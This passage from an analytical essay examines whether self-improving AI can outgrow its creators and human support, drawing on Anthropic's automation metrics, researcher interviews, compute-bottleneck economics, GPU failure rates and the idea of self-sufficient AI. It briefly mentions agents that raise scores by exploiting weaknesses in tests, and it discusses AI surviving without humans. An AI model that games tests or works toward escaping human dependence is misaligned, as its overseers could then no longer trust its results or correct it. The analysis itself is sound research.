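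The figure is a share of the code, and State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects a popular post that had reported it as a share of the staff. The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress. By June, Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and by the third quarter over 45 times as much. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

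Amdahl's law accounts for much of the gap. Suppose engineers used to spend 40% of their time writing code. If AI made that part instantaneous, they would get through their work only 1.67 times as fast, however much code they produced. They would still have to decide what to build, wait for experiments and work out what the results meant. Faster coding also changes what people ask for. A chart that nobody would have spent an afternoon programming becomes worth having when it takes a minute, and it counts towards the total amount of code as much as a better way to train a model does.

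Anthropic's staff also probably overestimated the benefit. In a survey of 130 of them, the typical answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic said its figures for code and output probably overstated the real gain.

In September the company published a different measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

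None of it was at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at this level would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it to use without human involvement. "Leads" is slightly misleading because a person still chose the task, as the secretary did when she asked for a timetable.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic calculated the 26% figure. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude assigned the levels. Claude was therefore grading its own contribution, and the copies may share its mistakes. Checks by people outside the company would make the figure more reliable.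 Even so, rating errors alone can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, unless the raters' standards also changed.

Claude could also lead a quarter of the tasks and contribute much more or much less than a quarter of a model's improvement, if most of that improvement came from a few ideas. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, points out that no company systematically reports how much of its models' improvement comes from ideas that AI had. They consider it unclear how much AI is speeding up its own development.

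Sarma and colleagues also found that no system disclosed by October 2026 sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The finding covers only disclosed systems, and companies have reasons to keep their most advanced ones secret. But it agrees with Anthropic's report that Claude had not reached level 5 in anything the company measured.

None of this rules out recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that such improvement doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself. People, AI agents, automatic tests and data centres can form the loop together, as long as each round of improvements makes the next round easier. By this definition, Anthropic as a whole may already be improving itself recursively. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, similarly notes in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*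 (2026) that people have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next. However, we can learn little from a loop that includes several thousand skilled employees about what would happen if they left.

*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) makes this objection by comparing AI to the attempt to make living, self-replicating matter from ordinary chemicals. Over seventy years, biologists have made many of the components but nothing that keeps itself going. Improving parts of an AI system under human direction may likewise be very different from creating a process that sustains itself. The comparison is a useful warning, but unlike in artificial life, the AI loop already runs with people in it, and their share of the work has fallen quickly.

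### Work with a score and work without one

The people still involved increasingly decide what should be done instead of doing it themselves. In a study of people who use Claude to write software, Anthropic classified the decisions in each session. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and what counted as finished, but only 20% of those about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. Users may keep the planning because the goals are theirs, so this doesn't prove that Claude would plan badly.

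Tests of research ability are more informative. In Anthropic's project on weak teachers and strong students, AI agents did better than two researchers at a research task. But people had set the problem and chosen the score, so an agent could try a method and discard it if the score didn't rise. An agent that can work this way has less need to tell good ideas from bad ones in advance.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Someone had already set each session's goal, which narrowed the sensible choices.

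*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* argues that a program would have had no score to follow to discover calculus or the theory of evolution, and concludes that people will keep supplying the major new ideas in AI for the foreseeable future. That prediction may not last, because human scientists had no score to follow either and still made these discoveries. Something in their training and surroundings evidently helped them recognize promising ideas, and a model could in principle learn to recognize them too.

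A creator needs this kind of judgement only if her system is meant to do research. The secretary knows better than any expert what her school needs, and her timetable doesn't require a new scientific theory. Someone who wants a system that invents better AI would have to know which inventions are worth pursuing, or rely on people who do.

### Five levels of self-improvement

The September 2026 paper *The Last AI Built by Humans* proposes five levels by which a self-improving system could take over such decisions. It comes from researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. According to CNA's summary, an AI at level 1 carries out a procedure that engineers designed. At level 2, it chooses how to improve itself. At levels 3 and 4, it works out what new information or experience it needs, and it keeps adapting after people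 have started to use it. At level 5, it also keeps improving the methods by which it improves.

An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and passes to later versions. A chatbot that corrects its answer when a user complains therefore isn't on the scale. The secretary's script qualifies, since each accepted version replaces the last, but it is at level 1 because the procedure she set at the start never changes.

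The levels measure how much a system decides for itself, not how capable it is. In the early 1980s, Eurisko already had something like the ability that defines level 5, since it could revise the heuristics it used to find new heuristics, but it used this ability badly. AlphaGo Zero followed its engineers' procedure throughout and became the best Go player in the world. An amateur who wants a capable system may do better with a level 1 procedure designed by someone competent than with a system that chooses its own procedure.

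There is little evidence so far for the higher levels. UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* mentions A-Evolve-Training, a system that tried different ways to train a language model with 30 billion adjustable numbers and used the results to plan its next attempts. Over four cycles, it slightly improved the model's test scores. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, objected that programs have improved through feedback for decades, and that an AI able to do its own research and develop its own training and hardware would be far harder to build. The Chinese researchers say their approach needs a great deal of computing and human oversight, and warn that a system may raise its scores by exploiting weaknesses in the tests, as the agents at Anthropic did.

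Progress is likely to be uneven. According to the paper, the route is fairly clear in software engineering but much less so in robotics and scientific discovery. The paper gives no dates for any level.

### What 25 researchers expected

Another way to estimate how long people will remain necessary is to ask AI researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were at universities, including five students, and the other five worked for other businesses or non-profits.

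Seventeen interviewees described roughly the same path, in which AI systems would first become very good at programming, then take on parts of research, and eventually carry out whole projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but sixteen interviews included doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds. Compute was the most common limit, mentioned in eleven interviews, and data came up in five. People at the leading companies mostly thought the way ahead was clear, while those at universities more often saw major obstacles.

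Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can produce any number of ideas. Ashby had made the same point about geniuses and noisy radio valves. A PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which. The student argued that AI might find this hard because models tend to learn what is typical in their data and miss the exceptions. AlphaGo got past typical human play by playing against itself, but a new research idea can't be scored until somebody has tried it.

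One researcher at a leading company thought there was a "bootstrapping level", a minimum ability a model needs before it can improve without people. His test was whether the model could evaluate and rank its own answers. Above that level, he said, a shortage of human time would no longer limit progress. His threshold applies to the model, so it would be the same whether an expert or a beginner started the system.

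The interviews are more useful as a source of arguments than as a count of opinions. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only about one in seven agreed to talk. They had found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. People who dismiss the subject rarely write papers about it or accept such invitations. Even in a random sample of 25, a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. Also, one person sorted the answers into themes, and nobody checked the sorting independently.

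Expertise may not help much with the question either, because the company researchers and the academics both had reasons for their views that had little to do with whether they were true. The company researchers had seen rapid progress firsthand, but sceptics pointed out that their employers benefit from bold predictions. After decades of broken promises, one academic said that anybody who raised an intelligence explosion in their circles risked looking like a crackpot. Both groups also gave their views months before Claude led even 1% of Anthropic's research.

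### Whether an unskilled creator can use the same work

Both the records and the interviews show that AI systems still rely heavily on skilled people. But an unskilled creator often benefits from those people's work as much as a skilled one does, and in those cases the reliance doesn't support the creator-limit claim. A company sells the secretary the same model it sells a professional programmer, at the same price. In AIDE², every rewrite in the main run came from an agent that Weco's staff had spent two years developing. Somebody who licensed such an agent would get similar rewrites without doing that work.

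Some of the skill needed may be very rare. Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research, suggests in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind the biggest advances. If he is right, most professional programmers depend on them as much as the secretary does. Once a company has built these researchers' ideas into a model it sells, customers can benefit from the ideas without understanding them.

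Companies don't sell everything, though. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view in the study by Field and colleagues, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for themselves, and only a fifth expected them to release such models to the public. The usual reasons were that a company wouldn't want to help its competitors and would need its limited compute for its own research. Cost would exclude most people anyway. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Neither the secretary nor an excellent programmer on an ordinary salary could pay for that many. These limits on what an amateur can build come from ownership and money, so learning to program wouldn't remove them.

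A skilled creator still has an advantage when someone has to choose other people's work, combine it and notice when it has gone wrong. Several of the 25 researchers expected AI to find choosing good research ideas harder than carrying them out, so a creator may not be able to leave this judgement to the model. That supports a weaker form of the creator-limit claim, that a creator's poor judgement makes her system worse than it could have been with the same model. It doesn't support the strong form, because the system can still be far better than its creator at the task.

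Hanson's argument was also about whether one project could outpace the rest of the world, while the creator-limit claim is about whether a system can surpass its creator. The secretary's system certainly won't outpace the world, since every other school can rent the same model, but it could still draw up better timetables than she ever will. An amateur almost certainly won't build the most capable AI in the world, but the same is true of nearly every expert.

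## Hardware, electricity and repair

The physical version of the dependence claim is that a self-improving system stays limited by the chips it runs on, which other people design, manufacture, power, cool and replace. The system can't repair a burnt-out processor by writing better code, for example. Peter Bentley, the computer scientist who criticised the five-level scale of self-improvement, makes this objection in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, arguing that recursive self-improvement also takes better hardware, better training and testing in the real world.

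Real-world testing can slow hardware improvements. Eurisko could simulate 10,000 naval battles because the game's rules could be programmed into a computer. A system that designed a new memory chip would have to wait for a factory to make it, then run it for months or years to find out how long it lasts. A more intelligent system might need fewer tests, but it would still have to wait for some of them.

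### What a large training run needs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a training run in unusual detail. Meta, which owns Facebook, trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI calculations. Each GPU has stacks of fast memory in its package, and cables and switches connect the GPUs.

The GPUs all work on the same calculation and exchange results at every step. If one fails, the others can't continue, and the whole job may have to restart from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's numbers. A GPU that slows down can hold up thousands of others, and it is harder to find because nothing has crashed.

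When tens of thousands of GPUs paused or resumed together during the training run, the data centre's power use changed almost instantly by tens of megawatts. Meta said these swings stretched the limits of the grid. Midday heat also changed the speed of training by 1 to 2%.

### How often the parts fail

Over 54 days, Meta's training run stopped 466 times. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned, for example to update software, and 419 were unexpected. About 78% of the unexpected ones came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Meta used 16,384 GPUs, so the rate was one unexpected interruption per

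(16,384 × 54) / 419 ≈ 2,100 processor-days

At this rate, somebody with a single GPU would have an interruption about once in six years. Meta had one about every three hours, and a job on 100,000 GPUs would have one every half hour. More durable parts would help, but with so many parts, failures would still be frequent. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on network software, cites an estimate that network connection failures alone would probably stop a job on 100,000 GPUs within half an hour, even if each connection lasted five years on average.

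Meta has published newer figures since Llama 3. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, that is one interruption per 3,500 GPU-days, a clear improvement on Llama 3. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an interruption every 50 minutes. The paper's figure for that size is every 18 minutes, so very large clusters seem to fail more often than their size alone would predict.

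Restarting a job of that size took up to ten minutes, which left eight minutes in every 18 for training, or 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues therefore divided the GPUs into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. This reduced the delay to three minutes and raised the useful training time to 80%. Better software therefore nearly doubled the work the same chips could do without making them more reliable.

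Most recovery is now automatic. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), dealing with failures took 56% of the training time for OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model. Llama 3's training needed significant human intervention only three times in 54 days, and over 90% of that time went on useful training. Meta has built a tool that finds the server responsible for a stalled job. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

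Faulty hardware that produces wrong numbers without crashing is much harder to deal with. On the 32,000-GPU job, Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions of this general kind to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, the only visible sign was that 32 of the model's two trillion numbers were absurdly large.

Software can automatically keep a job running by replacing a broken server with a spare, but the broken server stays broken until somebody fixes it. *Leto* (2026) cites two figures for how often restarting on the same hardware resolves a failure: 22.7% in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and 73% in a study with 256 GPUs. Newer chips may not fail less often. Nvidia's H100 had 3.2 times as many serious memory errors per GPU as the older A100, possibly because it has more memory.

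*ReviveMoE* also reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI data centres, and that many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer. If this rate applied to whole servers and nobody repaired them, between 54% and 78% would still work after a year, and between 5% and 30% after five years. A system that kept making its software more efficient might do more with the remaining servers for a while, but eventually they would all fail.

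### How far thinking can replace computing

A shortage of chips would limit a self-improving system even if nothing ever broke. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes compute, and an AI system that took over their work would have to do the same. A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let Y be the speed of progress, L the amount of research labour and K the amount of compute, each equal to 1 today:

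Y = (0.5/L + 0.5/K)^−1

If K stays at 1 and AI systems supply ten times as much labour, Y rises to about 1.8. With unlimited labour, it reaches only 2. Amdahl's law gives the same figures for a job in which half of the work gets faster.

The formula assumes that labour is a poor replacement for compute. A more general version lets this vary:

Y = (0.5 L^ρ + 0.5 K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The first formula is the case where ρ is −1. Economists often describe the same property with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is below 1, no amount of labour can get past a certain ceiling. The table gives the speed of progress for several values, with compute fixed at today's level.

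| ρ | Elasticity | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 32 | no limit |

A small change in ρ greatly changes the ceiling on the speed of AI progress, but has much less effect before the system gets near that ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, reports that estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit AI progress to between about two and 100 times its present speed.

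The essay gives several reasons to distrust those estimates. They come from industries such as manufacturing, where the ratio of labour to capital in the data typically varied only about twofold, whereas self-improving AI might increase research labour by a factor of thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, not cleverer ones. And AI researchers can often learn about a large model by training a small one, while a factory can't replace its production line with a small experiment. The essay tentatively puts ρ between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, so compute would become a serious obstacle only after a great deal of progress.

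### Why the estimates disagree

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from the behaviour of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above the level at which there is a ceiling.

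Whitfill and Wu then considered the case where researchers have to test their ideas on models almost as large as the leading ones. Each unit of compute had become cheaper, but the leading models had grown so quickly that the cost of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. Using nearly the same data, they now estimated an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

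The data aren't enough to show which version is right. There were only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research differently. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. Whitfill and Wu, who also worked on the later paper, agree there that their findings were inconclusive.

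Forethought's essay has a good argument against the pessimistic version. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer nearly full-size experiments could be run. If those experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't. However, total compute rose throughout the period, so the argument doesn't show that algorithms would keep improving if compute stopped rising.

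AI researchers also need chips to run on, which the simple formula ignores. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) considers what would happen if the number of chips stayed fixed. Progress could then keep accelerating only if AI took over research tasks quickly enough, since the tasks left to people would delay the rest. AI would also have to do each task with less and less compute, since the same chips would have to cover more tasks.

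Tadepalli compares both rates of improvement with the growth of research staff. A result above 1 means that progress pays for the extra effort that the next advance will take. AI's efficiency has risen about 2.51-fold a year and the number of staff about 2.36-fold, which gives

ln 2.51 / ln 2.36 ≈ 1.07

The corresponding figure for taking over tasks is 3.45. Both conditions therefore hold, but the first only barely. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published estimates, both held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, whose shortage Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure.

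Cunningham and colleagues are less optimistic about the present. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Algorithms have to become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. In recent years, efficiency has grown roughly in line with research effort, so self-improvement can sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, based on what engineers have reported since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the effect would have to be five to ten times stronger for self-improvement to sustain itself.

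These researchers disagree partly because AI companies don't publish how much of their compute they use for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. For now, the evidence fits both an acceleration that sustains itself on existing chips and one that soon fades.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

The number and quality of chips don't have to stay fixed, because AI could also help increase both. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could contribute to better AI: improving the software, designing better chips, or using robots to build more chips.

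The delays differ greatly. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and smaller software changes take much less. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but making enough of the chips to matter takes many months. A new chip factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up software first, then chip design, then chip production. They also expect chip design to be harder for AI to learn than software, partly because experienced engineers pass on much of their knowledge in person, which leaves less for a model to train on.

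Chip production is the slowest route, but it may be the most likely to sustain itself. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress would keep accelerating at about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip design alone and 80% for chip production alone. In software, each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. A population of robots that can build more robots and factories doubles its output when it doubles in size, as long as it has enough raw materials. The percentages are judgements made on the assumption that AI already does all the work and no government blocks progress.

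In the meantime, companies depend on the ordinary supply of chips and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to five-fold a year since 2010. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it, and that can't continue indefinitely. Limits on electricity, investors' money and eventually the size of the economy may also slow growth. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, but even a company with unlimited money would have to wait for somebody to build the factories and power stations.

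### Renting, saving and repairing

If a system rents its hardware, neither it nor its creator has to know how to replace a faulty memory chip, but somebody still does. The school secretary rents hardware without thinking about it, and so do large AI companies. OpenAI, for example, has relied heavily on Microsoft's data centres. Renting is the usual reply to the claim that a system depends on people, but it shows only that the creator doesn't have to be able to maintain the hardware.

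A system can also learn to do more with the hardware it has. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen very quickly, partly because chips have become cheaper. Tadepalli cites an estimate that excludes this effect, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the same chips could do about ten times as much of this work after two years. Training has also become more efficient. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

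Better software could make a system much more capable without adding chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could make existing chips about ten trillion times more useful before reaching physical limits. Nobody can check this figure, but even a tiny fraction of that improvement would be dramatic. A system that reached those limits would still need electricity and repairs.

Robots may eventually do the repairs. Much of the work in a data centre is replacing parts and plugging in cables, which is less demanding than building a chip factory. But when AI models recently wrote programs for a robot, even the best model failed at about a quarter of the delicate jobs. Failures that frequent would cause a lot of trouble among expensive machines. Even a robot that could replace every faulty part would need new parts, which come from factories all over the world.

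### AI that could survive without people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has proposed a milestone that would end this dependence. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines it as a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. The systems would have to produce chips, electricity and the robots that maintain everything, because they couldn't keep copying themselves for long otherwise. Cotra thinks this is plausible within five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036.

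The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never happen. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his conversation with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, covers the shortcomings of today's humanoid robots and the importance of tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have but never write down. Chip manufacturing depends heavily on this knowledge, which supports Lee's doubts but doesn't show that the milestone is impossible, since a robot could acquire practical knowledge through practice, as people do. But practice in a factory takes time and ruins materials, so it can't proceed as quickly as AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess.

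Intelligence alone wouldn't let an AI system keep itself running without people. Yamakawa (2024) expected AI to surpass human intelligence within a decade, but argued that maintaining oneself in the physical world, as a living organism does, is a fundamentally different ability. Bacteria have this ability, but even the most capable language model can't replace its own power supply. A model that knew how to run every factory it needed might still depend on people because nobody had built the robots to do the work.

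These limits are nearly the same for every creator. If the school secretary and one of Meta's best engineers each started a self-improving system, both would have to wait for the same chip factories and rely on the same power stations. The engineer would get more out of the available hardware, as Salpekar and colleagues did, so her system might improve faster or on a larger scale. But however well she programmed, it would still depend on the people who make the chips and keep them running.
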